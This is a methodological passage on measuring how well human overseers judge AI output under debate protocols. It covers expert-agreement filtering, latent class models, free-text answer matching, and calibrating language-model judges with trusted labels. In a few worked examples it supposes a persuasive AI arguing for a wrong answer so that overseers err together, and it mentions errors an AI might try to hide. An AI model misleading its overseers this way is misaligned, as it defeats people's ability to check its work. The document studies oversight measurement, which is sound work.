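Filtering can hide the benefit of a protocol. In this example, as before, 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard. Two experts are each right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. An unaided overseer is right on 85% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones. Debate raises these figures to 87% and 75%, so it helps mainly on the hard questions.

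The experts agree on 90.5% of easy questions but only 54.5% of hard ones. Dropping the questions they disagree on cuts the share of hard questions from 30% to 21%. The table gives the overseer's accuracy, with the gains calculated before rounding.

| | Unaided | With debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, true accuracy | 76.0% | 83.4% | 7.4 |
| Questions where the experts agree, true accuracy | 78.8% | 84.5% | 5.7 |
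| The same questions, scored against the agreed key | 78.2% | 82.1% | 3.8 |

The first drop in debate's gain, from 7.4 to 5.7 points, comes from losing hard questions. The filter removes a fifth of all questions. Two-thirds of the removed questions are hard, and debate's true gain across the whole removed set is 14.1 points. The second drop comes from mistakes in the answer key. The agreed answer is wrong on only 5% of the remaining questions overall, but it is wrong on 22% of the hard ones, which account for most of debate's gain.

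Filtering still beats scoring every question against a single expert, which would show a gain of only 3.1 points. Nor does it help to require more experts to agree:

| Experts who must agree | Questions kept | Hard share of those kept | Key wrong on hard ones | True gain on those kept | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100% | 30% | 35% | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 21% | 22% | 5.7 | 3.8 |
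| 3 | 70% | 14% | 14% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 58% | 6% | 4% | 3.1 | 3.0 |

When five experts must agree, the answer key is nearly perfect, and the measured gain from debate almost equals the true gain on the questions that remain. But nearly all of those questions are easy, so the experiment accurately measures the gain on questions that hardly need debate.

Keeping only the questions that experts agree on can overstate or understate a protocol's benefit, depending on whether the protocol helps more on easy or hard questions. If debate added ten points on easy questions and nothing on hard ones, its true gain would be 7.0 points over all questions and 7.9 where two experts agree, so the filter would overstate the gain. Experimenters who have discarded the contested questions can't tell which way their estimate is biased.

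### Why Begg-Greenes does not carry over

In a partially verified medical study, everyone has an index test result but some people lack a reference result. The Begg-Greenes correction uses the index results of these unverified patients to estimate their disease status. In the QuALITY debates, every question had reference labels, but the discarded questions had no overseer verdicts, which are the equivalent of index results, so the correction cannot be applied to them.

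Running overseers on every question before applying the filter wouldn't be enough either. The correction allows selection to depend on the overseer's verdict, but the filter selects on whether the experts agree. Agreement depends on the question's difficulty, which also affects whether the overseer is right. Statisticians would call the discarded data "missing not at random", and Stahlmann and colleagues note that analysts cannot tell from the data alone which kind of missingness they have.

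In a debate with randomly ordered answers, the correction would not change the score. A question is equally likely to pass the filter whether the overseer picks answer A or answer B, so the analyst would give both verdicts the same weight. The unaided overseer's score would stay at 78.2%, when the true accuracy is 76.0%.

### Why a latent class model learns nothing from unanimous labels

A latent class model estimates error rates from how often raters disagree, and a unanimity filter removes every disagreement between the experts. In the three-rater formula, two experts who always agree have a c of 1. Both must also have the same c with the overseer, so the formula for an expert's accuracy becomes 1 × c / c = 1. The model therefore estimates that both experts are perfect, and its estimate of the overseer's accuracy is just the raw score against the key.

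The complete labels contain more information, but the analyst still has to allow for difficulty. The two experts agree on 79.7% of all the questions in the example. The three-rater formula gives an estimated accuracy of 89% for the experts (the true value is 86%), 79% for the unaided overseer and 83% for the assisted overseer. The estimated gain from assistance is 4.0 points, which is hardly better than the filtered comparison.

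If the analyst can sort the questions into easy and hard, applying the formula to each group separately recovers the full 7.4 points. But estimating the assisted overseer's accuracy on hard questions with a standard error of five points would take about 1,100 hard questions, each with two expert labels.

### Keeping the contested questions

The most direct remedy is to test overseers on questions that haven't been filtered by agreement, but the questions experts disagree on are hard to score. When two experts disagree about a question with two possible answers, one is right and the other is wrong, so scoring overseers against a randomly chosen expert gives every overseer 50% on average, however good they are. Contested questions need a third opinion, preferably from someone with more time or better sources than the first two experts.

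Some contested questions have no right answer for a third expert to find. On such a question, a good overseer reports a probability near 50%. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment already gave probabilities, so experimenters could score overseers on these questions by how close their probabilities were to 50%, and report the results separately.

Releasing the raw labels takes much less work. Pang and colleagues published the writer's answer alongside the majority answer, and the two differ on 274 of the original 7,620 questions. Khan and colleagues mention that the dataset also records how many readers thought each question was answerable. A question can count as hard even if its readers were not unanimous, so researchers could run new debates on hard questions where one reader dissented and compare the results with those for hard questions where all readers agreed. In future experiments,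 researchers should also publish the questions they reject, with every label, so that others can see what the filter removed.

Another option is to weight each kept question by the inverse of its chance of passing the filter. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) describes this approach for medical tests. In the cancer example, one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of those biopsies would count ten times. This gives the same result as Begg-Greenes.

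In the worked example, each hard question would get a weight of 1.83 (1/0.545) and each easy one a weight of 1.10 (1/0.905). This would raise the measured gain from 3.8 to 4.7 points. Correcting for the key's mistakes separately in each group would raise it to the full 7.4, but the analyst would need to know how often the agreed key is wrong on hard questions.

Weighting fails when some kinds of question had no chance of passing, because none are left to weight. It is also unstable when the chance is small. If five experts had to agree, each remaining hard question would count about eight times, and a set of 100 questions would contain only about six of them. Changing one verdict would then move the result noticeably, much as one extra false negative does in a screening study. When Arifin and Yusof simulated a rare condition and a test with 90% sensitivity, both weighting and Begg-Greenes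 understated the sensitivity by about six points with 200 patients, but the bias nearly vanished with 1,000.

Experimenters can avoid guessing at these chances by setting one themselves. They could keep every question on which the experts agree and a random quarter of the rest, then count each question in that quarter four times. Out of 1,000 questions, this would add about 50 to the 797 that the filter keeps, few enough for someone who hasn't seen the debates or the overseers' verdicts to adjudicate carefully. Unlike in discrepant analysis, the experimenters would choose which questions to re-examine without looking at the verdicts.

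If the adjudicator were always right, the expected gain in the example would rise from 3.8 to 5.9 points. The remaining shortfall comes from questions where both experts chose the same wrong answer, so the adjudicator would also have to check a random sample of the questions they agreed on.

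## Can free-text answers be scored in the same way?

Besides choosing between options, an overseer who rejects an AI's medical advice may have to explain in writing what is wrong with it. The methods described so far work only on verdicts that an analyst can count as the same or different, so someone must first turn the free text into such verdicts.

### Why the standard model needs fixed categories

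Dawid and Skene's model estimates each rater's error rates by pooling that rater's verdicts over many questions, so the same categories must recur across questions. "True" and "false" recur, but a free-text answer such as "the dose is too high for a child" may apply to only one piece of advice.

A long list of categories is also a problem, because with K categories each rater has K × (K − 1) unknown error rates. A list of 50 kinds of error would mean 2,450 unknown rates per rater. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, point out that exact agreement becomes rarer as the number of possible answers grows, until every annotator may give a different one. A simpler model gives each rater a single accuracy and needs no fixed list, but the analyst still has to know when two answers are the same.

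With free text, it can be hard to decide whether two overseers gave the same answer. One may write that the advice ignores the patient's kidney disease, and another that the drug would build up in her blood. They may mean the same thing even though their answers share no significant words. If the advice has several real flaws, two overseers can also name different ones and both be right.

### Agreement on a rare answer

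One advantage of open answers is that people who are wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, exactly one of them flawed. Two raters each find the flawed step 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other 19 steps. They both name the flawed step on 36% of solutions, but the same wrong step on only 0.4 × 0.4 / 19, or 0.8%. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If there were only two options, two wrong answers would always match, so the same raters would be right 69% of the time when they agreed.

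This advantage can disappear if both raters read the same AI argument. Suppose the AI argues that a harmless step is the error, and on some solutions it persuades both raters. In every row of the table, each rater is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Situation | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, independent errors | 36% | 16% | 69% |
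| Twenty steps, independent errors | 36% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Twenty steps, argument misleads both on 10% of solutions | 40% | 10.5% | 79% |
| Twenty steps, argument misleads both on 20% of solutions | 45% | 20.3% | 69% |

In the last row, agreement on one step out of 20 is no better evidence than agreement on one of two options, but an analyst who assumed independent errors would still put the chance at about 98%.

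If wrong answers never coincide, two raters agree only when both are right, so their agreement rate is the product of their accuracies. The three-rater formula then uses the agreement rates directly:

a1² = A12 × A13 / A23

The analyst no longer has to assume that raters are right more than half the time, but one expert and one overseer are still too few.

### Marking each answer right or wrong

The simplest adaptation is to have a marker read each answer and record whether it is correct. The overseer's accuracy is then the share of answers that are correct. In diagnostic terms, that share is a prevalence and the marker is the imperfect test, so the Rogan-Gladen formula can adjust the estimate if the marker's error rates are known. If they aren't, a latent class model needs at least three markers for each answer. Extra overseers can't replace the markers, because each overseer writes a new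 answer that someone has to mark.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists mark 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently marked 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. But they accepted most criticisms, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Assuming both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only a little over a third of the time. With two markers, the data can't show whose rejections were right.

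A marker can also ask for an explanation of the error as well as a verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. They tested separately whether language models noticed that a solution was flawed and whether the models identified the flaw. The table covers 191 difficult science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. The models date from early 2025 or before.

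| Model | Accepted the correct solution | Rejected the flawed solution | Identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 92% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 56% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 75% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 68% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution, but also 62% of the correct ones. A judge that rejects most solutions gets credit for noticing flaws it hasn't found. Asking the judge to identify the flaw removes most of that credit, but a person or model then has to decide whether the judge and the expert described the same flaw. In this study, a Claude model made that decision, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured some styles of explanation.

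Experts also found it much harder to say what a flaw was than to notice that there was one. Two programmers agreed on whether a piece of code worked 96.6% of the time. But for 314 explanations that reached the right verdict about the code through faulty reasoning, their accounts of the fault matched only 26.4% of the time.

This figure is low partly because of how the researchers calculated it. In most cases only one programmer had found any fault, and the researchers used that person's comment as the key and scored the other's against it. Errors by the Claude model are unlikely to be the main cause, because the model would need to have missed more than half of the real matches for the true rate to be 60%.

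On medical questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, outside clinicians identified the same problem as the reference clinician in 34.4% of 125 flawed answers. The mismatches seem to have occurred mainly because the outside clinicians often saw no problem, since they rejected only 44% of flawed answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

An analyst can instead group answers that mean the same thing and treat each group as a category. Braylan and colleagues describe a model of this kind for short answers, which Lin, Mausam and Weld published in 2012. It uses a Chinese restaurant process, in which each new answer either joins an existing group or starts a new one, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance. An answer is more likely to join a larger group than a smaller one. The model suits questions with a single, distinct correct answer.

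Free-text answers introduce another fallible rater, the matcher, which is the person or model that decides whether two answers count as the same. Suppose the three raters in the running example (90%, 80% and 75% accurate, with independent errors) answer in free text and their wrong answers never coincide. A matcher that recognises 87.1% of real matches and 96.8% of non-matches would lower the estimated accuracies to 84%, 75% and 71%. If the analyst knows the matcher's error rates, correcting each agreement rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula before estimating the accuracies would recover the true values.

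Those two error rates come from the study of AI reviewers, which used GPT-5.4 as its matcher. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, even if they cited different evidence. There were 65,704 pairs to compare, far too many to check by hand. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these rates to correct the share of similar pairs:

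| Authors of the two criticisms | Similar, uncorrected | Similar, corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction changes the human figure most, because real matches between people are rare. At these error rates, about half of the matches that GPT-5.4 found between two human reviewers would be false. The false-match rate is estimated from only three mistakes in 94 pairs.

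The correction also assumes that GPT-5.4 makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of pair. But the calibration set contained no pairs written by two humans, and the researchers call it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates transfer to such pairs.

The false-match rate from the calibration set may be too high for pairs written by two humans, because the mix of pairs differs. Two different complaints about the same figure are easier to mistake for a match than complaints about different parts of a paper. Such pairs made up 29% of the dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, but only about 9% of those written by two humans. If all three false matches were of this harder kind, the false-match rate for human pairs would be about 1%, and their corrected overlap would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%. AI reviewers would still overlap more often than humans do, but less than four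 times as often instead of six times.

Agreement with a human reviewer was weak evidence that an AI's criticism was correct. Scientists accepted 84.4% of the AI criticisms that had a human match and 81.8% of those that had none, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.23). False matches may explain part of why the difference was so small. The study compared each AI criticism with an average of about 23 human ones. At a false-match rate of 3.2%, and if the matcher's mistakes were independent, a criticism that no human had made would still have about an even chance of being matched. Papers also have many real weaknesses, so a criticism isn't suspect just because only one reviewer made it.

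### Splitting an answer into parts

A grader can split a long answer into claims, or check it against rubric items such as "mentions the drug interaction". Each claim or item then gets a yes-or-no verdict, so the usual categories apply again. But the grader may drop or distort a claim when splitting the answer, and checking a rubric item requires deciding whether the answer's wording satisfies it, which is another form of matching.

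In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check AI answers about politics and current events. A language model extracted claims that were specific, made a single assertion and could be understood on their own. The four AI systems averaged between 11 and 19 such claims per answer. Specialists with fact-checking experience then judged whether the evidence supported each claim in a test set of about 300.

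The specialists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). The researchers had chosen the claims so that about 20% were unsupported. If the specialists rejected claims at that rate, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on about 80% of claims, compared with the 68% expected by chance.

The experts mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Under the guidelines, they were to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

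A senior fact-checker also reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. The review has the same weakness as discrepant analysis, because it could not uncover false claims that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

Claims in the same answer don't provide independent evidence, because an overseer who misunderstands the topic will probably misjudge several of them. Kim and colleagues found that about a quarter of the variation in whether criticisms were correct, measured in log-odds, was between papers, although some of this may reflect how strict each paper's scientist was. If the correlation between errors on the same answer were 0.2, then by the formula for repeated verdicts, 15 claims would be worth about four independent ones. Analysts can allow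 for this by resampling whole answers instead of single claims when they calculate uncertainty, and by adding a random effect for each answer to a latent class model.

An answer can also be bad even when every part of it is correct. Ten true sentences of medical advice may leave out the one warning the patient needed. A rubric can include that warning only if its author thought of it beforehand.

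### Measuring distances between answers

Braylan and colleagues calculate how far apart each pair of answers is and model those distances instead of the answers themselves, so they don't have to decide whether two answers match. Their simplest method chooses the answer with the smallest average distance from the others. A fuller model, *multidimensional annotation scaling*, places the answers to each question in an abstract space and estimates where the truth lies, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. It also allows for differences in difficulty. On tasks such as translation and marking passages of text, they found that their general methods matched or beat models built for a single task.

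With free-text answers, the distance function can make errors just as a rater can, and the person running the task has to choose it. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) notes that Krippendorff's alpha also relies on such a function. There are standard measures of how close a translation is to a reference, but critiques are harder to compare because contradictory ones can share almost every word, as in "the dose is too high" and "the dose is not too high."

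Kim and colleagues' review study gives some idea of how large this problem is. They also tried matching criticisms with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that a computer can measure distances between texts. The two embedding models classified 77% and 80% of the calibration pairs correctly, even though they had tuned the cut-off on those same pairs. Language-model judges got 89% to 93% right.

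Distance models are also designed to find the best answer, whereas an oversight experiment has to measure how often the overseer is right. An annotator's estimated reliability depends on the chosen distance measure and doesn't translate directly into an accuracy. The models rely on annotators' errors cancelling out. If several overseers repeat a persuasive AI's mistaken argument in their own words, their answers will lie close together, and the model will tend to estimate that the true answer is close to theirs.

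### When there is no single right answer

All these models assume that each item belongs to one true class. Braylan and colleagues advise against combining answers when many different ones are equally valid. In peer review, for example, one human reviewer's criticism matched another's criticism of the same paper only 3.4% of the time. A model that assumed each paper had one correct criticism, and that wrong criticisms never matched, would put the reviewers' accuracy at √0.034, or 18%. Yet scientists accepted 92% of the criticisms from each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79% of those from the lowest-rated.

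The assumption also fails when raters agree on the facts but apply different standards. Suppose 70% of claims are clearly supported, 20% are borderline and 10% are clearly false. Lenient raters accept the borderline claims, strict raters reject them, and nobody makes any other mistake. A latent class model fitted to three raters gives these results:

| Raters | Claims the model treats as true | Estimate for the overseer |
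|---|---|---|
| Two lenient experts and a strict overseer | 90% | Sensitivity 78%, specificity 100% |
| Two strict experts and a lenient overseer | 70% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 33% |

The latent class here is the experts' shared standard, and the overseer's "errors" are departures from it. Measuring those departures may still be useful if the experimenters want overseers to apply the experts' standard. But if an AI's arguments make overseers stricter, the experimenters can't tell from the model whether the overseers have become worse at judging facts or have only moved their threshold.

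Experimenters can restore a single right answer by planting one known flaw in each solution and asking overseers which step contains it, which also turns free text back into a choice from a list. Recchia and colleagues did this with their science questions, and asked the experts who edited the flawed solutions to make the first error unambiguous. Yet a language model shown both the correct and the flawed solution picked the same first error as the answer key only 74% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but the researchers note that reasonable people can also disagree about whether a misleading but technically true step counts as an error.

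## Does a small set of trusted labels work better?

If experimenters can establish the right answers to even a small set of questions, called the calibration set, they can measure error rates directly instead of inferring them from agreement. A cheaper rater, usually a language-model judge, then scores the overseer on many more questions, and the experimenters correct the rater's scores for the errors it made on the calibration set.

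Here a case is positive when the overseer's verdict is right. The cheap rater's sensitivity is the share of the overseer's right verdicts that it agrees with, and its specificity is the share of wrong verdicts that it disagrees with.

Unlike the standard latent class model, this method works even when raters share errors. In an earlier example, an expert and an overseer who had read the same debate agreed on 79% of questions, and the three-rater formula gave the overseer's accuracy as 83% when it was actually 80%. A large calibration set would show that the expert agrees with 93.1% of the overseer's right verdicts and disagrees with 77.5% of the wrong ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives (0.79 + 0.775 − 1) / (0.931 + 0.775 − 1), which is 80%. Shared mistakes lower the expert's measured specificity, the 77.5% figure, so the correction already accounts for them.

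### Three ways to use the labels

Suppose an overseer and a language-model judge answer the same 1,000 questions. The overseer is right 80% of the time and the judge 75%, with independent errors. The experimenters obtain trusted answers to a random 100 of the questions, and the overseer happens to do slightly better than usual on these:

| | Judge agrees with the overseer | Judge disagrees | Total |
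|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| Overseer wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

On the other 900 questions, the judge agrees with the overseer 65% of the time.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the estimated error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula. The judge's sensitivity is 63/84 and its specificity is 12/16, both 75%. The overseer's estimated accuracy is therefore (0.65 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or 80%. The paper's confidence interval allows for chance variation in both sets of questions.

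Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's score is from the trusted score on the calibration set, and adds the difference to the judge's score on the other questions:

estimate = judge's score on the other questions + (trusted score − judge's score on the calibration set)

This gives 0.65 + (0.84 − 0.67), or 82%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the trusted score and gives the judge a weight, λ:

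estimate = trusted score + λ × (judge's score on the other questions − judge's score on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples. It replaces each judge verdict with the probability that the overseer is right, given that verdict. In the calibration set, the overseer was right on 63 of the 67 questions where the judge agreed (94%) and 21 of the 33 where it disagreed (64%). Averaging these probabilities over all 1,000 questions gives 83.5%. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ gives the same estimate at the best λ, about 0.27 here.

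The table compares the methods for judges of three different accuracies. The standard errors are in percentage points and come from the papers' variance formulas.

| Method | Estimate in the example | Standard error, 60% accurate judge | 75% accurate judge | 90% accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 84.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80.0% | 26 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82.0% | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
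| Efficient estimator | 83.5% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Rogan-Gladen gives exactly the right answer here only because the calibration counts match the judge's true error rates. Over repeated samples, it would be the least accurate of the four, and the efficient estimator would be the most accurate. A 75% accurate judge hardly improves the efficient estimator, because its 900 extra verdicts help only as much as about 19 more trusted labels would. The same number of verdicts from a 90% accurate judge would help as much as about 92 more labels.

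### Why a weak judge widens the interval

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by Youden's index, which is close to zero when a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. At an index of 0.2, the formula turns a one-point error in the judge's score into a five-point error in the estimate. Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity are magnified in the same way, so the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the index.

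Prediction-powered inference avoids this because it adds a correction instead of dividing. The efficient estimator gives a weak judge little weight and relies on the trusted labels. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where the judge had 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the efficient estimator's.

They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using Claude Opus 4's results against three other models. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a random 10% as the calibration set. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had Youden's indexes between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with the efficient estimator. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so judges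 this weak don't seem to have made the estimates more precise.

Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than trusted labels alone. Under this formula, even with unlimited judge verdicts, the judge must be at least 85% accurate if the overseer is right half the time, and 89% accurate if the overseer is right 80% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required accuracy, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

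### Using one calibration set for several debaters

Rogan-Gladen is still useful when the calibration questions aren't a random sample. Suppose experimenters calibrate a judge with 75% sensitivity and specificity on questions where the overseer is right half the time, then use it on questions where the overseer is right 80% of the time. The judge marks the overseer right on 65% of the new questions. Prediction-powered inference corrects that figure by the gap between the judge's score and the trusted score in the calibration set. Both scores are 50% there, so the estimate stays at 65%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 80% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

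This suggests saving labels by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this approach on two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. "Shared" means Fiedler measured the judge's error rates only on Qwen's answers.

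| | Biology (95% interval) | Mathematics (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's uncorrected scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction treated many of Gemma's rejected right answers as wrong, which reversed the ranking and made the error larger than with no correction. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly, but its interval narrowly missed the true difference. That miss could be chance, because the study used a single random split of the questions.

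Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's Youden's index for each system and the difference between the two indices. In biology, the difference was clearly nonzero, a sign that a shared correction was unsafe. In mathematics, the difference was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

If error rates measured on system B are applied to system A, the bias in A's estimated accuracy is:

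bias = [A's accuracy × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − A's accuracy) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's Youden's index

"A's sensitivity" here means the judge's sensitivity when it scores A. In an oversight experiment, A and B could be two debaters. Suppose a more persuasive debater lowers the overseer's accuracy from 80% to 70%, and the judge, which also reads the debates, falls in specificity from 75% to 65%. Correcting the scores with the judge's old error rates would overestimate the overseer's accuracy by 0.3 × 0.10 / 0.5, or six points. The experiment would report a fall of four points instead of ten.

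Experimenters can often avoid this without collecting more labels. In Fiedler's study, each model wrote its own answers, so each needed its own trusted labels. But in a debate between two fixed answers, the same trusted label applies whichever model is debating. With trusted answers to 100 questions, experimenters can run every new debater on those questions with fresh overseers and measure the judge's error rates again. If the AI writes new advice each time, they need new labels for that advice.

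### Limiting the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from a few trusted labels by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. They use maximum likelihood, as in a latent class model, except that the truth is known for the calibration items. Each calibration item contributes the joint probability of its trusted label and the judge's verdict, while each unlabelled item contributes only the probability of the verdict. They choose the accuracy and error rates that make these data most likely, keeping the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates within set ranges.

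The ranges could come from earlier research, but in the experiments they are 75% credible intervals calculated from the same calibration labels. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments, which is the same problem as scoring an overseer. They used the model's disagreements with a judge as the cheap signal. Limiting the error rates to these ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Sorting items by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30% on a second dataset.

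Ranges for the judge's error rates taken from outside the experiment could help more, but they could also bias the estimate if they were wrong. In the worked example with a 75% accurate judge, knowing both error rates exactly would cut the standard error from 3.7 points to 2.5. If the experimenters fixed the judge's specificity at 85% when it was 75%, their estimate would be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 questions, the total error would be slightly smaller than the efficient estimator's. With ten times as many questions and labels, it would be more than twice the efficient estimator's, because the bias wouldn't shrink.

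### What 40 labelled questions can show

An evaluation of Redpine Science, a service that gives AI systems access to scientific papers, shows how little a few expert labels may settle. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their own company's product on 179 clinical questions in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. One AI agent could search the web, and another could also use Redpine Science. A language-model judge counted how many of the required facts each agent stated for each question. By the judge's count, Redpine Science raised the share of required facts stated from 70.2% to 80.1%, a gain of 10.0 points after rounding (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2).

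Experts then labelled both agents' answers to 40 of the questions. Correction by prediction-powered inference raised the estimated gain to 15.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so the experts' labels didn't rule out that the product made no difference.

The interval is wide mainly because of which questions the experts labelled. The judge had scored the agents equally on 88 of the 179 questions, and experts labelled only two of those 88, so each of the two stood for about 44 questions. If one of these two questions required two facts and an expert changed the verdict on one fact for one agent, the estimated gain would move by about 12 points.

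Applying the basic formula to only the 22 questions in the study's random core, which all three experts labelled, gives a very different figure, a gain of 5.0 points. The gain on these questions was 24.9 points according to the experts and 29.9 according to the judge, so the calculation is 10.0 + 24.9 − 29.9 = 5.0.

The experts also often disagreed about whether an answer stated a fact. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, below the 0.80 minimum Dorm and Vesterbacka had set in advance for declaring the judge adequate, so they drew no conclusion about its adequacy.

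### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these methods assume the calibration labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that human evaluators either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If the calibration labels come from the expert in the running example, the overseer's estimated accuracy will approach 74%, the rate at which the two agree, instead of the correct 80%. More labels from the same expert will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

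A calibration set is therefore most useful when its labels are better than ordinary expert labels. For example, several experts could work on each question with more time and better sources, without seeing the debates. An ordinary expert could then label the other questions in place of the language-model judge. With 100 trusted labels and 900 from a 90% accurate expert, the efficient estimator's standard error would be 2.9 points, as in the last column of the table of methods.

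### Answers that don't depend on expert opinion

For some tasks, experimenters can establish the truth without asking an expert. In mathematics, a computer program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. A successful check leaves almost no doubt that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original question. Counting unproved claims as false would make the reference standard miss many true claims, much as blood culture misses many cases of typhoid. Using only claims that someone has proved or disproved avoids this but removes many of the hardest claims.

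Programs are easier to check because experimenters can run them, but tests cover only some inputs. Suppose 100 of an AI's programs are wrong and the tests catch 80 of them. Overseers reject 72 of those 80 but accept all 20 that the tests missed, because those bugs are too subtle for people to detect either. Experimenters would report a specificity of 90%, although the true figure is 72%. Tests also reveal little about whether a program is secure or does what its user wanted.

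Experimenters can plant errors in any subject to create answers they know are wrong. If an expert and an overseer both check the same items, the experimenters can measure the mistakes each makes and the ones they share. But this works only if the unaltered parts are correct, and overseers may behave differently if they suspect planted errors. The main uncertainty is whether the planted errors resemble those an AI would make or try to hide.

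Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 answers to science questions from prepared sentences. Each answer included a random selection of the ten facts on its question's checklist, and usually replaced a missing fact with a similar sentence that didn't state it. The correct verdict on every checklist item was therefore known without anyone labeling it. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present.

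These error rates depend partly on how Zhu wrote the answers. Similar judges made almost no errors on an earlier, easier set, so Zhu made the task harder. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a different choice of facts could have changed the rates considerably.

The known answers also showed why one judge's verdicts can't replace trusted labels. Zhu calculated internal consistency, a measure of how well the ten checklist items agree in ranking the answers. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Without the correct verdicts, someone might have concluded that the judge was unreliable, when the low figure mostly reflected how Zhu had built the answers.

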